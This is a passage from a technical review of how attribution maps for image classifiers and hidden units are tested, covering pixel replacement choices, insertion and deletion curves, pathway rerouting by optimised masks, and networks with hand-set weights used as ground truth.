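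In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) added Gaussian noise to the inputs of small networks and plotted an upper estimate of the output error against $\sigma$. The estimate rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, whereas the linear formula for added noise predicts that the error grows in proportion to $\sigma^2$ without limit.

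Their network for handwritten digits also departs from the formula when only some pixels are perturbed. Perturbing a quarter of the pixels should cut $\sum w_i^2$ to about a quarter, so the same increase in error should take twice the noise. It took about three times as much: the error doubled at $\sigma = 0.15$ with noise on every pixel and at 0.46 with noise on a quarter of them. The error levels off partly because its score cannot exceed 1. A hidden ReLU unit's activation has no upper limit, so it might keep growing.

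The linear formula may also explain why Gaussian noise reduced accuracy far more than zeros did in Han and colleagues' experiment with recorded ReLU states. Fixing those states makes a network linear in its input pixels, except for its pooling layers. With an all-zero image, the class scores then depend only on the constants that the recorded states let through, while noise adds a random term to every score.

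### Pixel values in real images

The zero in the formulas corresponds to a colour in an image, and which colour depends on how the researcher scaled the pixels.

| Pixel scale | Colour of zero | Effect of flipping the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | black | every value except black leaves the valid range |
| −1 to 1 | mid-grey | an exact photographic negative, always valid |
| mean subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation | the dataset's mean colour | contrast reverses around the mean, and some values can leave the valid range |

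"Set to zero" can therefore mean different things within one paper. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) scaled ImageNet photographs to the range −1 to 1 but standardised Food101 pictures of dishes, so zero was mid-grey in the ImageNet tests and the average food colour in the others.

Ancona and colleagues scaled their handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1. Zero is halfway between the two, so zeroing a blank pixel changes it as much as zeroing an inked one. This helps explain how the empty middle of a handwritten digit 0 could receive high scores in their experiment. If they had coded the background as 0, zeroing it would have changed nothing. They call zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice. A real pixel could have any value used as a replacement, so a network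 cannot distinguish a missing pixel from one that happens to have that value.

Flipping the sign of a standardised pixel can move it outside the valid range. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet networks subtracts 0.406 from the blue channel and divides by 0.225, so valid blue values run from −1.80 to 2.64. Flipping the sign turns a blue brightness of $v$ into $0.812 - v$, so any brightness above 0.812 becomes negative. For a white pixel, the network receives a blue brightness of −0.188, which no photograph contains.

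Some software prevents this by clipping, which moves each invalid value to the nearest valid one. Clipping changes what the test measures. Inversion should move a blue value of 0.9 by 0.988, twice as far as zeroing does, but clipping limits the move to 0.9. The factor of four then fails even for a linear unit. Clipping also affects noise. With $\sigma = 1$, about 4% of replaced blue values fall outside the range. When noise is added to a black pixel, half of the draws fall outside it, and clipping them makes black pixels brighter on average. The change made by added noise then depends on the pixel values.

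*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte, 2026) describes an attribution experiment in which clipping changed the images far more than the added noise did. To find out which parts of small photographs mattered to a classifier, Butkus and colleagues moved a 5 × 5 window across each image, added Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ inside it, and recorded the drop in the probability of the correct class. They then clipped the standardised pixels to the range from 0 to 1. About half of such values are normally negative, meaning darker than average, and clipping set all of these to 0, the mean colour. For a pixel 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, this change is 30 times the standard deviation of the noise. They explain in their appendix that the perturbation acted as a partial occlusion. By the linear formulas, gradient maps should score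 best on a test with Gaussian noise alone, but clipping made the test closer to one on which gradient times input scores best.

The three replacements also leave different visual structure. Zeros remove everything inside the perturbed area and create an edge around the kept region. Inversion reverses the contrast but leaves every edge in place. A unit that detects the outline of a wheel, whether light on dark or dark on light, may still fire when the wheel is in the inverted part of the image, so a mask that missed the wheel could pass the test. A small change under inversion is therefore weaker evidence for a map when the unit responds to shape regardless of contrast.

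Gaussian noise destroys existing edges and adds fine texture. A unit that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, with weights 1 and −1, detects edges. On a flat patch its activation is 0, and it stays 0 when the patch is zeroed or sign-inverted. When Gaussian noise replaces the patch, the unit's average squared activation is $2\sigma^2$. Units that respond to fine detail are common in early layers, so noise can cause large changes in them even where the photograph contained nothing of interest.

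### When removing pixels raises the response

Mask A raised the activation of a linear unit by removing a negative contribution, and the same happens in trained networks. Ancona and colleagues found that zeroing pixels with negative attributions raised the class score in their digit classifier.

In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) set randomly chosen pixels of ImageNet photographs to zero and found that the average size of the gradient in a ResNet50 was highest when 60–80% of the pixels were zeroed. They call this quantity "network activation", but it isn't the value of any unit. A linear unit's gradient is the same whatever the input, so the result is evidence of strong nonlinearity. It doesn't show that hidden units fire more strongly on images with most of their pixels missing.

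The finding supports the earlier concern that a gradient map computed on the full photo may be unreliable once a mask has replaced most of the photo.

### The off-distribution objection

A photograph that is nine-tenths grey or noise is unlike anything in a normal training set. Training did not determine how a hidden unit should respond to such an image, so the change in activation may reflect the image's strangeness more than the loss of evidence. Brocki and Chung raise the same objection to tests on class scores, where a drop in accuracy after a perturbation may come from the missing information or from the unfamiliar input.

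Comparing a map with random masks removes only some of the problem. Random masks produce unfamiliar images too, but a compact kept region is unfamiliar in a different way from scattered single pixels.

In an occlusion experiment, Butkus and colleagues covered a fifth of each image with one randomly placed square of the mean colour. The accuracy of networks trained without such squares fell from 87.2% to 67.7%. The squares hid part of the object in many images, but they also introduced a shape absent from the training images, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two causes.

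*Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of losing information from the effect of the zeros themselves, in networks that classify recordings of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. Some of these networks accept any number of electrodes, so the researchers could delete an electrode's signal from the input instead of replacing it with zeros. Both operations remove the same information. When the researchers zeroed each electrode with a probability of one half, a network called BrainOmni lost 12.8 percentage points of accuracy, the largest average loss of any network in the comparison. When they deleted the electrodes instead, it lost 2.4 points, so most of the damage came from the zeros.

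BrainOmni was also the most robust to added noise. When the researchers perturbed only the electrodes most relevant to each task, its accuracy fell 2.0 points under noise with twice the signal's power, 12.0 points when they zeroed those electrodes and 3.8 points when they deleted them. An attribution map tested on this network with zeros could therefore look far more or far less accurate than the same map tested with noise, depending on whether large or small changes score better. These figures come from brain recordings, so the difference may not be the same size for a hidden unit in an image model.

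Vision transformers allow the same kind of deletion, since self-attention works with any number of tokens. A researcher could drop the patches outside the mask and keep the original position codes for the rest. The network would still receive far fewer tokens than usual, but no false colours or edges. Convolutional networks have no equivalent because they need a value at every pixel.

Luo and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors near the output of a ResNet50 for natural photographs, photographs with added Gaussian noise and photographs with randomly zeroed pixels. In a two-dimensional plot, the vectors for zeroed pixels overlapped with those for natural photographs, and the vectors for noise did not. This is some reason to prefer zeros to noise, but it contrasts with the BrainOmni result, and a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions. The zeroed pixels were also scattered,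 which leaves traces of every object visible, so a preservation mask that blanks out one large connected area may have a different effect.

### More natural replacements

Researchers have tried to reduce the problem by filling the perturbed area with something closer to a real image. The linear formula helps show what each fill can detect, because the change depends on $r_i - x_i$, the new value minus the old one.

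Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings. It takes little compute, needs no training and creates no sharp border. But it barely changes smooth areas, so a unit that responds to blue sky will keep firing when the sky is blurred. The test will then pass a mask that leaves the sky out. Blur mostly tests for evidence in fine detail. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) groups blur with plain colours and noise as a heuristic fill. It cites earlier work which found that such fills take images far from the training data and cause maps to highlight irrelevant pixels. Its own experiments do not include blur, so they don't show how blur compares with zeros.

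Inpainting uses a second network to draw plausible content from the pixels that remain. The result looks more like a photograph, but the inpainting network may redraw the evidence that the mask was supposed to remove. If a mask keeps half of a dog's face, the inpainting network may complete the face, so that $r_i$ is close to $x_i$ and the activation hardly changes. This lets poor masks pass a preservation test and makes important pixels look unimportant in a deletion test. The second error is the one Popescu and colleagues emphasise. Inpainting also takes considerable computation. Ancona and colleagues describe an older method that fills patches with values predicted from their surroundings as extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed colour.

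Knockoffs are meant to avoid both errors. In statistics, a knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that has the same relationship to all the other variables as the original but carries no extra information about the outcome. Swapping any set of pixels for their knockoffs should leave an image that still looks typical of the dataset, and the knockoffs should correlate as little as possible with the pixels they replace. For a linear unit, ideal knockoffs would act like Gaussian replacement with noise that has the texture of real images.

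Popescu and colleagues made knockoffs of handwritten digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws it from that code. They set each pixel to zero in turn, passed the image through the autoencoder and took the redrawn value for that pixel. The length of the code was critical. A code of 16 numbers overfitted and gave a poor balance between realism and difference from the original, so they used 5.

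They then searched for the smallest region that supported or destroyed the classification of each digit, using three fills: the background colour, inpainting and knockoffs. To score a region, they cropped the image to it, enlarged the crop and checked whether the classifier still recognised the digit, with a bonus for small crops. Knockoffs had the best average score, but scores differed greatly between digits. In one set of results, knockoffs did best for 0, 3 and 8, while inpainting did best for six of the other seven.

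The knockoff of a 3 often looked like an 8, so using it as the fill helped reveal the strokes that distinguish the two digits. For other digits, the knockoff was sometimes a typical example of the same digit, and the method then failed to pick out what mattered. The same failure would affect a hidden unit, because a fill that contains another example of the unit's preferred pattern will keep it active under any mask. The evidence is also limited to handwritten digits, which are far easier to imitate than photographs.

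### Training on perturbed images

A researcher can train the network on perturbed images, so that they resemble its training data, instead of making them look normal. Brocki and Chung did this by zeroing random pixels and small squares in about half of the training batches. This takes only one extra round of training, whereas remove-and-retrain tests require training new networks for each attribution method.

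They then compared two curves for each attribution method. Both show the score of the predicted class as the researchers zero more and more pixels, starting with the most important pixels in one curve and with the least important in the other. The larger the area between the curves, the better the method separates important pixels from unimportant ones, and a random order gives an area of 0. The results for a ResNet50 trained on Food101 were:

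| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Training with zeroed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size only | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Gradient times input, size only | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Gradient times input, with sign | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, with sign | 11.6 | 67.7 |

The linear formula predicts that signed gradient times input should beat the plain gradient when the replacement is zero. The plain gradient did better under ordinary training, but signed gradient times input won by a wide margin after the extra training. The two rows without signs are identical, so the advantage comes from the sign, which indicates whether each pixel raised or lowered the score. Brocki and Chung suggest that artifacts hid this information in the ordinary network because zeroing pixels with negative scores should raise the class score, but the unfamiliar input lowered it at the same time. In the retrained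 network, the class score did rise at first.

This is the strongest evidence among the four remedies because it covers three image datasets, with the same pattern for signed methods in each. However, the training lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101 and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet. The perturbations used in training also have to resemble those in the test. A network trained on images with one blanked-out rectangle kept its full accuracy on Food101, but its class scores still fell immediately when the researchers zeroed scattered pixels. By a rough calculation from their settings, even the most heavily perturbed training images had only about half of their pixels zeroed on average. A preservation test with a 10% budget zeroes 90%, so its images might still be out of distribution for a network trained this way.

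Training on noise may also damage the maps. In the 2025 paper, Luo and colleagues further trained a ResNet50 on images with added Gaussian noise and altered brightness, and the gradient-based maps they show became visibly worse. They suggest that the network had learned to ignore the perturbations that one of the mapping methods relies on. Their evidence is a set of example pictures and doesn't directly contradict the gains in the table, which come from zeroed pixels and a numerical test.

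A more basic drawback of retraining is that it changes the hidden units. After retraining, a neuron may respond to something different, and an SAE trained on the old activations may no longer fit the new ones. Training on perturbed images is therefore useful for comparing attribution methods in general, but it can't check a map of a particular unit in a network already in use.

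## Insertion and deletion curves read inside the network

A preservation test at one budget can favour a map by luck. For example, a map that ranks a dog's eye first may score higher than another map at 5% of the pixels but lower at 20%. Insertion and deletion curves reduce this problem by running the test at many budgets with the same ranking.

### From one budget to a curve

To draw an insertion curve, a researcher starts with a blank image, restores the input's parts from most to least highlighted by the attribution map, and records the target activation after each step. A deletion curve starts with the full image and removes parts in the same order. If the researcher divides each recorded activation by the original activation, the insertion curve ends at 1. A good map makes the insertion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early.

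The area under the curve summarises it in one number. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, compute it as a plain average over a set of levels $Q$:

$$V_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \phi(x_q).$$

Here $x_q$ is the image with the lowest-ranked fraction $q$ of its pixels replaced, and $\phi$ is the probability of the class being explained. For deletion, $x_q$ has its highest-ranked pixels replaced instead. For a hidden unit, $\phi$ is the ratio $a'/a$.

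The area rewards a high activation, whereas a preservation test rewards an activation close to the original. The two disagree when a curve rises above 1, as in this made-up example:

| Share of the image restored | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Insertion area | 0.82 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
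| Average distance from 1 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

Map C has the largest area, but map A keeps the activation closest to its original value. To measure preservation, a researcher should therefore average the curve's distance from 1.

Curves rise above 1 when parts of the image suppress the unit. Suppose four patches contribute 5, 4, −2 and −3 to a linear unit, which gives an activation of 4. Restoring them in that order gives 5, 9, 7 and 4, so the curve peaks at 2.25 times the original activation before the suppressing patches bring it back down. This peak does not indicate a fault in the map, because for a linear unit with zero as the replacement, ranking patches by their signed contributions gives the largest possible insertion area.

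For a linear unit without a constant term, the insertion and deletion curves also carry the same information. After any number of steps, the patches restored in one test are the patches removed in the other, so the heights of the two curves add up to 1, and a low deletion area guarantees a high insertion area. This rule does not hold for real classifiers. In Zhang and McMillan's comparison on ImageNet photographs, Integrated Gradients had the lowest deletion area of any method on VGG16 (0.039, the best score) but also the lowest insertion area (0.098, the worst). A likely reason is that the top pixels in its maps are scattered, so removing them ruins a picture quickly but restoring them rebuilds it slowly.

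### Restoring patches to recover an SAE feature

The most direct use of these curves on hidden units is by Han and colleagues, who introduced CaFE, the method that traces SAE features back to image patches. They trained one SAE per layer of the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 on 500 million image patches from ImageNet. They then restored patches of a photograph to a blank canvas and recorded the activation of a single SAE feature, at layers 9, 16 and 22.

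Han and colleagues compared CaFE's attribution maps with the usual labelling practice, which ranks patches by how strongly the feature fires on them. For the maps, they tried AttnLRP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution by running the model on many subsets of patches.

Ranking by attribution recovered the activation faster than ranking by firing strength, and AttnLRP did best among the four attribution methods. The gain was modest for features that fire where their evidence is, as expected, since the two rankings should mostly agree there. In the 2026 extension, Kim and colleagues repeat the comparison and report that attribution "generally outperforms" activation ranking across layers, with Integrated Gradients close behind AttnLRP. Both papers plot the curves and describe the ranking in words, but neither gives a table of the areas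 under them.

Neither paper lists a random order among its comparisons. The result therefore shows that attribution is better than the usual practice of ranking patches by firing strength, but not how much better that practice is than chance. It may be no better than chance for features that fire only on the class token, because their firing strength doesn't rank the patches.

Han and colleagues also considered deletion but left it out of the results. Removing the selected patches immediately drove the feature to zero under every ranking, so the curves could not be used to compare the methods. In the abstract, they still claim that CaFE "more effectively recovers or suppresses feature activations", but the published curves support only the claim about recovery.

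The four-patch example shows how this can happen. An SAE feature passes through a ReLU, so its activation can't go below zero. Removing the patch that contributes 5 takes the sum from 4 to −1, and removing the patch that contributes 4 takes it to 0. The feature is zero either way, so the deletion curve is the same whichever of these two patches a map ranks first. The insertion curves still differ, because one starts at 5 and the other at 4. Another possible explanation is that these features are fragile and blanking out any patch would silence them, in which case the deletion result gives no information about the chosen patches. Removing random patches would help distinguish the two explanations.

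The insertion test is an experiment on the input in which the researcher restores a patch and observes the effect. It establishes a limited causal claim, that restoring certain patches to a mostly blank canvas raises the feature's activation more than restoring others does. It doesn't identify which patches caused the activation in the full photograph, where the other patches were also present and attention could be distributed differently. Kim and colleagues disclaim formal causal identification and list strengthening their attributions with interventional probes as future work.

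### Removing concepts from one layer and reading another

The same curves can measure how one hidden layer affects another, without changing any pixels. The 2024 version of this experiment, described earlier, removed concepts from one block of ResNet50 and tracked a target concept in a later block. Kim and colleagues used the 2026 version to choose between attribution methods.

The experiment uses six blocks of the network, which form five consecutive pairs. Deleting a concept means setting its weights to zero at every position in the earlier block of a pair. The measurement is now the cosine between the target concept's direction and the best-matching PFV, divided by the value of that cosine when all the concepts are present.

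On 100 validation images, Integrated Gradients gave a sharper fall under deletion and a faster rise under insertion than gradient times input, LRP, a SHAP method or DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. All five methods attributed the same alignment score, so the comparison is fairer than one between methods with different targets.

As in the 2024 version, some of the insertion curves rose above 1 until the concepts with negative scores were added back. This can happen because each cosine is divided by the cosine for the full set of concepts. If the full set gives a cosine of 0.6 and the concepts with positive scores alone give 0.72, the curve's value is 1.2.

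A reading of 1 on these curves means that all the concepts are present, but the concepts only approximate the real activations. In two of the earlier blocks used here, the relative reconstruction error was 0.56 and 0.69, where an all-zero vector would score 1. The curves therefore describe how concepts combine in a rough copy of the layer's activity. Integrated Gradients may well be the best method for the original activations too, but the experiment doesn't test that.

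### Single ablations in an image generator

Insertion and deletion tests change many parts at once, and halfway through, the input is far from normal. Researchers can also remove one feature at a time and check whether each of the other features changes by the predicted amount. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does this in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text by removing noise in four steps.

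Their features come from transcoders. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a small sub-network inside the layer from its input, through a sparse list of features. This lets the researchers trace one feature back to earlier ones. They hold the model's attention pattern fixed, which makes the remaining computation almost linear, and divide the target feature's value before its ReLU among the earlier features. They then repeat this step for the most influential earlier features to build an attribution graph.

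The graph is a set of predictions about a simplified model, so Mazur and colleagues test it on the real one. For each of 86 graphs, they proceed as follows:

1. Pick the 30 features with the largest total influence on the other features in the graph.
2. Switch off one of them at one position, by subtracting its contribution from the sub-network's output in the original model.
3. Run the model and record how much the value before the ReLU changes for each of the other 29.
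4. Compare the sizes of these changes with the influences that the graph predicts.

This gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs per graph. On a fixed set of 30 targets, the rank correlation between prediction and result averaged 0.658 for graphs built with 500 backward passes and 0.691 for graphs built with 1,500. The graphs in the paper's main experiments use 1,000. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the graph ranks all the effects correctly, so these graphs contain much correct information but also many errors.

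The correlation may somewhat overstate the graphs' accuracy. Information flows upwards through the layers, so within a denoising step, at most one feature in any pair can affect the other. At least 435 of the 870 ordered pairs should therefore have a true effect of zero, and the graph predicts zero for them by construction. Unless the calculation leaves these pairs out, agreement on them raises the correlation. The test also uses absolute values, so it can't detect when a graph has the wrong sign for an influence.

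This design has an advantage over a deletion curve because it reads the feature's value before the ReLU. That value can keep falling after the feature's activation reaches zero, so it avoids the lower limit that made deletion useless for the CLIP features. Researchers could draw deletion curves for SAE features in the same way, by recording the encoder's output before its ReLU. Single ablations handle redundancy poorly, as with the two bicycle wheels.

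The test also covers only what the graph contains. For targets on the image side of the model, traced features account for an average of 46% of the quantity being explained, and error terms for another 30%. On the text side, features account for 84%. Even with a perfect score on the 870 pairs, features would explain only about half of an image-side target.

### When the output returns without the original activations

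Most published insertion curves plot the class score. Zhang and McMillan ask whether a sequence of images that restores the class score also restores the hidden activations that produced it in the original photograph. They call it pathway rerouting when the score returns but those activations don't, because the network reaches the same answer through features that did not support it in the original.

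To see whether the insertion score rewards rerouting, they built a method that maximises it directly. Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) adjusts five soft masks for each image, which keep roughly 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. Each mask lies inside the next larger one. For a mask $\alpha_q$ that should replace a fraction $q$ of $N$ pixels, EQO minimises

$$-f_y\big(\alpha_q * x + (1-\alpha_q) * R\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_q[p] - (1-q)N\Big|.$$

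The first term rewards a high class score $f_y$, measured before the network converts its scores to probabilities, and the second penalises a mask of the wrong size. $R$ is the replacement image. The average of the five masks gives one ranking of the pixels, which an ordinary insertion test then evaluates. EQO resembles the extremal perturbations of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, except that it optimises the whole curve and has no smoothness requirement.

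Zhang and McMillan compared the result with eleven existing methods on 3,000 ImageNet images per network. The table shows some of the results for ResNet50. VM and IBM are versions of EQO with a constraint described below. Here $\rho$ is an intervention measure, not the length ratio it denoted earlier.

| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | Cosine similarity | Squared error | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
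| Grad-CAM++ | 0.553 | 0.142 | 0.708 | 0.495 | 0.421 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.661 | 0.577 | 0.408 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.485 | 0.817 | 0.335 |
| EQO with VM | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.758 | 0.412 | 0.422 |
| EQO with IBM | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.757 | 0.415 | 0.458 |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.592 | 1.494 | 0.822 |

Unconstrained EQO has a far higher insertion area than the best existing method, which reached 0.566, but its maps look nothing like explanations. In a check on 100 images with VGG16, the largest connected region held only 2.4% of the top-ranked fifth of the pixels, compared with 76% for the VM version.

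#### Cosine similarity and squared error

For the two middle columns, Zhang and McMillan ran the original image and each partly restored image through the network and compared the activations in the last feature block. The figures average over the whole insertion path, which includes nearly blank images, so even good methods score well below a cosine similarity of 1.

Cosine similarity alone isn't enough to show the problem with EQO, because Integrated Gradients has a lower value. But Integrated Gradients also fails to restore the class, so it makes sense that its hidden activations stay far from the original ones. EQO restores the class with high confidence, yet its squared error is almost twice that of Integrated Gradients. The gap is larger in VGG16, where the error is 3.62 for EQO and 1.17 for Integrated Gradients.

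Errors of this size suggest that EQO makes the last block's activations too large. An all-zero vector would give a smaller error, and so would a vector of normal length in a somewhat wrong direction. A rough calculation from the reported averages implies that EQO's activation vectors are at least 1.5 times as long as the originals in ResNet50 and about twice as long in VGG16. Reporting the lengths separately would have shown this directly.

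The difference in squared error between methods also depends on the layer. In the first three stages of ResNet50, EQO and Integrated Gradients have nearly the same squared error, for example 0.045 and 0.046 in the first stage. Both methods scatter their pixels, which probably accounts for most of the early disturbance. Their errors diverge only in the last stage, so a researcher who compared activations in an early layer would not have noticed anything unusual about EQO.

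#### Removing the channels behind the original answer

A different hidden state doesn't prove that the network has stopped using the original features. The $\rho$ intervention checks this by removing them. Starting from the unperturbed photograph, the researchers set one channel of the last feature block to zero, choosing the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most. They add further channels in the same way until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less. Then they rerun the insertion test with all of these channels held at zero:

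$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion area with the channels at zero}}{\text{ordinary insertion area}}.$$

On the unperturbed photograph, the corresponding ratio is at most 0.5, because the selection stops there. The existing methods' ratios are somewhat lower in both networks, from about 0.34 to 0.46. Unconstrained EQO keeps 0.822 of its score in ResNet50 and 0.793 in VGG16, so its images depend on these channels much less than the photograph does.

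Two checks support the result. When the researchers removed the same number of channels at random in VGG16, every method kept at least 99% of its area, so the fall in area comes from the choice of channels. They also repeated the test at three layers of VGG16 with three stopping points, and EQO scored far higher than the other methods in all nine combinations.

A high $\rho$ can have more than one explanation. The selection stops as soon as the probability has halved, so channels outside the set may also have supported the original answer. EQO could score highly by activating those channels more strongly, which would be a milder fault than using features that were irrelevant to that answer. A low $\rho$ doesn't show that a map is good, since Integrated Gradients has the lowest value in the table but restores the class very poorly. Zhang and McMillan therefore recommend reading $\rho$ alongside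 the ordinary insertion area.

They set the channels to zero rather than to their mean because using the mean sometimes gave ratios above 1, which are hard to interpret. They acknowledge that zeroing can create unnatural hidden states.

#### A black image turned into any class

The third check replaces the photograph with an all-black image. The researchers have the method optimise its masks for each ImageNet class in turn, except the one the network already predicts. They count a success when the network predicts the target class for the final masked image.

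| Network | EQO, unconstrained | EQO with VM |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.8% | 0.1% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 97.1% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 100% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-Small (a vision transformer) | 99.5% | 0.1% |

A mask can do this because the replacement colour, the mean of the training images, is grey rather than black. The optimiser can blend the two at each pixel to draw a picture in shades between them. The network then classifies the pattern created by the mask as a goldfish.

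This is strong evidence that unconstrained optimisation can create the very evidence it is supposed to find. The test has limited use for attribution maps in general because it requires a method that searches for a mask. Computing a gradient map of a black image involves no such search.

#### ClipGrad

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, keeps the same optimiser and filters its gradients. During the backward pass, the gradient at each hidden unit shows which way the optimiser would move that unit's activation. The Value Matching (VM) rule sets this gradient to zero if the move would take the activation further from its value on the original photograph.

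Suppose a unit's activation is 2.0 on the photograph and 2.6 on the masked image. VM blocks the gradient if raising the activation further would help the class score, but lets it through if lowering the activation would help. The rule changes only the search for a mask, not the network's weights or forward computation.

Inactivated Binary Matching (IBM) is looser. It blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the photograph, and leaves the rest free.

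Both rules bring $\rho$ back to the range of existing methods or very close to it, but they lower the insertion area. With VM, the area falls from 0.849 to 0.590 in ResNet50 and from 0.729 to 0.512 in VGG16, which is still above the 0.566 and 0.487 of the best existing methods on the same images. IBM keeps more of the gain and has a better deletion area. Since the optimiser is otherwise identical, most of EQO's lead over ordinary methods seems to come from its freedom to move the hidden activations away from their original values.

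VM scores well on the cosine and squared-error measures partly because it restrains the activations they compare. Its results on $\rho$ and the black image are more independent of the rule, though these two tests can give conflicting results. A one-sided rule that blocks only decreases below the original activation has an ordinary $\rho$ of 0.424 in VGG16, but it turns the black image into the requested class 95.2% of the time.

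The evidence is weaker for transformers. On DeiT-Small, the researchers masked image tokens instead of channels, and the ratio was 0.453 for unconstrained EQO and 0.397 with VM. AttnLRP scored 0.467 and SLOC, another recent attribution method, scored 0.462. This measure therefore can't distinguish a method that reroutes from two that aren't suspected of rerouting. The remaining evidence for rerouting in the transformer comes from the black image and from the last attention layer, where the squared error was 0.260 without the constraint and 0.116 with it.

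### Tests that read only the class score

A researcher who sees a large insertion area on a class score can conclude that the chosen pixels produce the class on that sequence of images. These results weaken the further, common inference that the pixels do so through the computation the network ran on the photograph, which the area can't establish. The more directly a method optimises the area, the less its score should count as evidence for the map.

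Zhang and McMillan's figures are fairly reassuring for methods that don't optimise the curve. In both convolutional networks, Grad-CAM, its relatives and several gradient methods all lose more than half their insertion area when the original channels are removed. Their curves may be mediocre, but there is little sign that they were rerouted through other channels.

The class score can also give some warning without access to hidden layers. Unconstrained EQO had the highest insertion area in every setting and also the worst deletion area, with one tie. A pixel ranking that restores the class very quickly but removes it slowly is suspect. This pattern isn't a reliable sign of a problem, because the two areas can also diverge for harmless reasons, as they do for Integrated Gradients.

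The class score also measures exactly what some users want to know. For someone asking which part of a photograph is enough for the classifier to output "goldfish", the route through the hidden layers may not matter. Every partly restored image changes the hidden activations to some extent, and treating the original activations as the standard is a choice. Zhang and McMillan accept that their measures rank methods and set no threshold beyond which a map stops explaining the original prediction. They also suggest that more natural replacements might limit rerouting. Blur didn't do so in their tests, where unconstrained EQO led VM by 0.194 with zeros and 0.260 with blur.

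Measuring a hidden unit instead of the class score moves the problem to a lower layer. An optimiser aimed at one SAE feature could restore its activation through earlier features that were inactive on the photograph, and the insertion curve for that feature would look excellent. AttnLRP and the other methods in the CLIP experiments don't search for such a route, so the risk there is small. It is greater for optimised masks, which a preservation test can use to estimate how well any mask could do. Extremal perturbation, which uses smooth masks, had ordinary values of $\rho$ in both networks. If a researcher had used unconstrained EQO as the upper reference for ResNet50, the target would have been 0.849, and every map that didn't rely on features inactive on the original photograph would have looked poor by comparison. An optimised reference for a hidden unit should therefore keep the smoothness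 requirement. The researcher can check the reference by zeroing the earlier features that drove the unit on the original photograph and measuring how much of the restored activation remains.

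## Experiments in which the true drivers are known

When a map fails a perturbation test, either the map or the test may be at fault. Researchers cannot tell which from an ordinary photograph, because nobody knows which pixels drove the unit. They have therefore built cases in which they know the true drivers in advance. Most of this work dates from 2021 to 2023 and concerns the class scores of convolutional networks, but parts of it also apply to hidden units.

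A network trained on images in which only certain pixels predict the label may still ignore some of those pixels. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on two images. One had a rectangle in the center and a smaller one near the edge, and the other had two round shapes arranged in a similar way. The network classified both images correctly, and it still did so when given only the shapes near the edge. When given only the central shapes, it did no better than guessing. An attribution map that left out the central shapes would therefore be right, but it would be scored as wrong if the design of the images were used as the ground truth.

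Some newer work still uses the images alone to define the true map. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places small circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and treats the shape's pixels as the true map. The background doesn't predict the class, so it is reasonable to count attribution scores there as errors. This map is less reliable within the shape, because a network might recognize a square from one corner.

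### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting every weight themselves. Their main network finds the patch color that covers the most pixels. Each image has four patches of different colors on a dark grey background, RGB (20, 20, 20). About half the pixels inside each patch also have the background color.

The network begins with color detectors. A few ReLU units can form a function $I_N(v)$ that equals 1 when the whole number $v$ is $N$ and 0 for any other whole number. The detector for the color $(R, G, B)$ then computes

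$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big),$$

which is 1 for a pixel of exactly that color and 0 otherwise. The later layers add up these outputs, so the score for each color is its number of pixels. In the true map, pixels of the winning color get 1, pixels of the other patch colors get −1 because they lower the winner's probability, and background pixels get 0.

The researchers also made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar inputs, as trained networks often do. Extra channels, connected to the counting layers by random weights, switch on at any pixel whose color is neither a patch color nor the background color. They stay off for every image in the dataset, but a black pixel switches them on, even though black is hard to tell apart from the background by eye.

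Zhang and colleagues evaluated each map with F1, which combines precision (the share of the map's total score that lies on relevant pixels) with recall (how fully the map covers those pixels). The pass mark was 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | pass with the true background color as the baseline, fail with black |
| DeepSHAP (an extension of DeepLIFT) | passes if the signs are ignored, fails on positive or negative pixels alone |
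| LIME (scores whole segments of the image) | passes with two of three segmentation algorithms |
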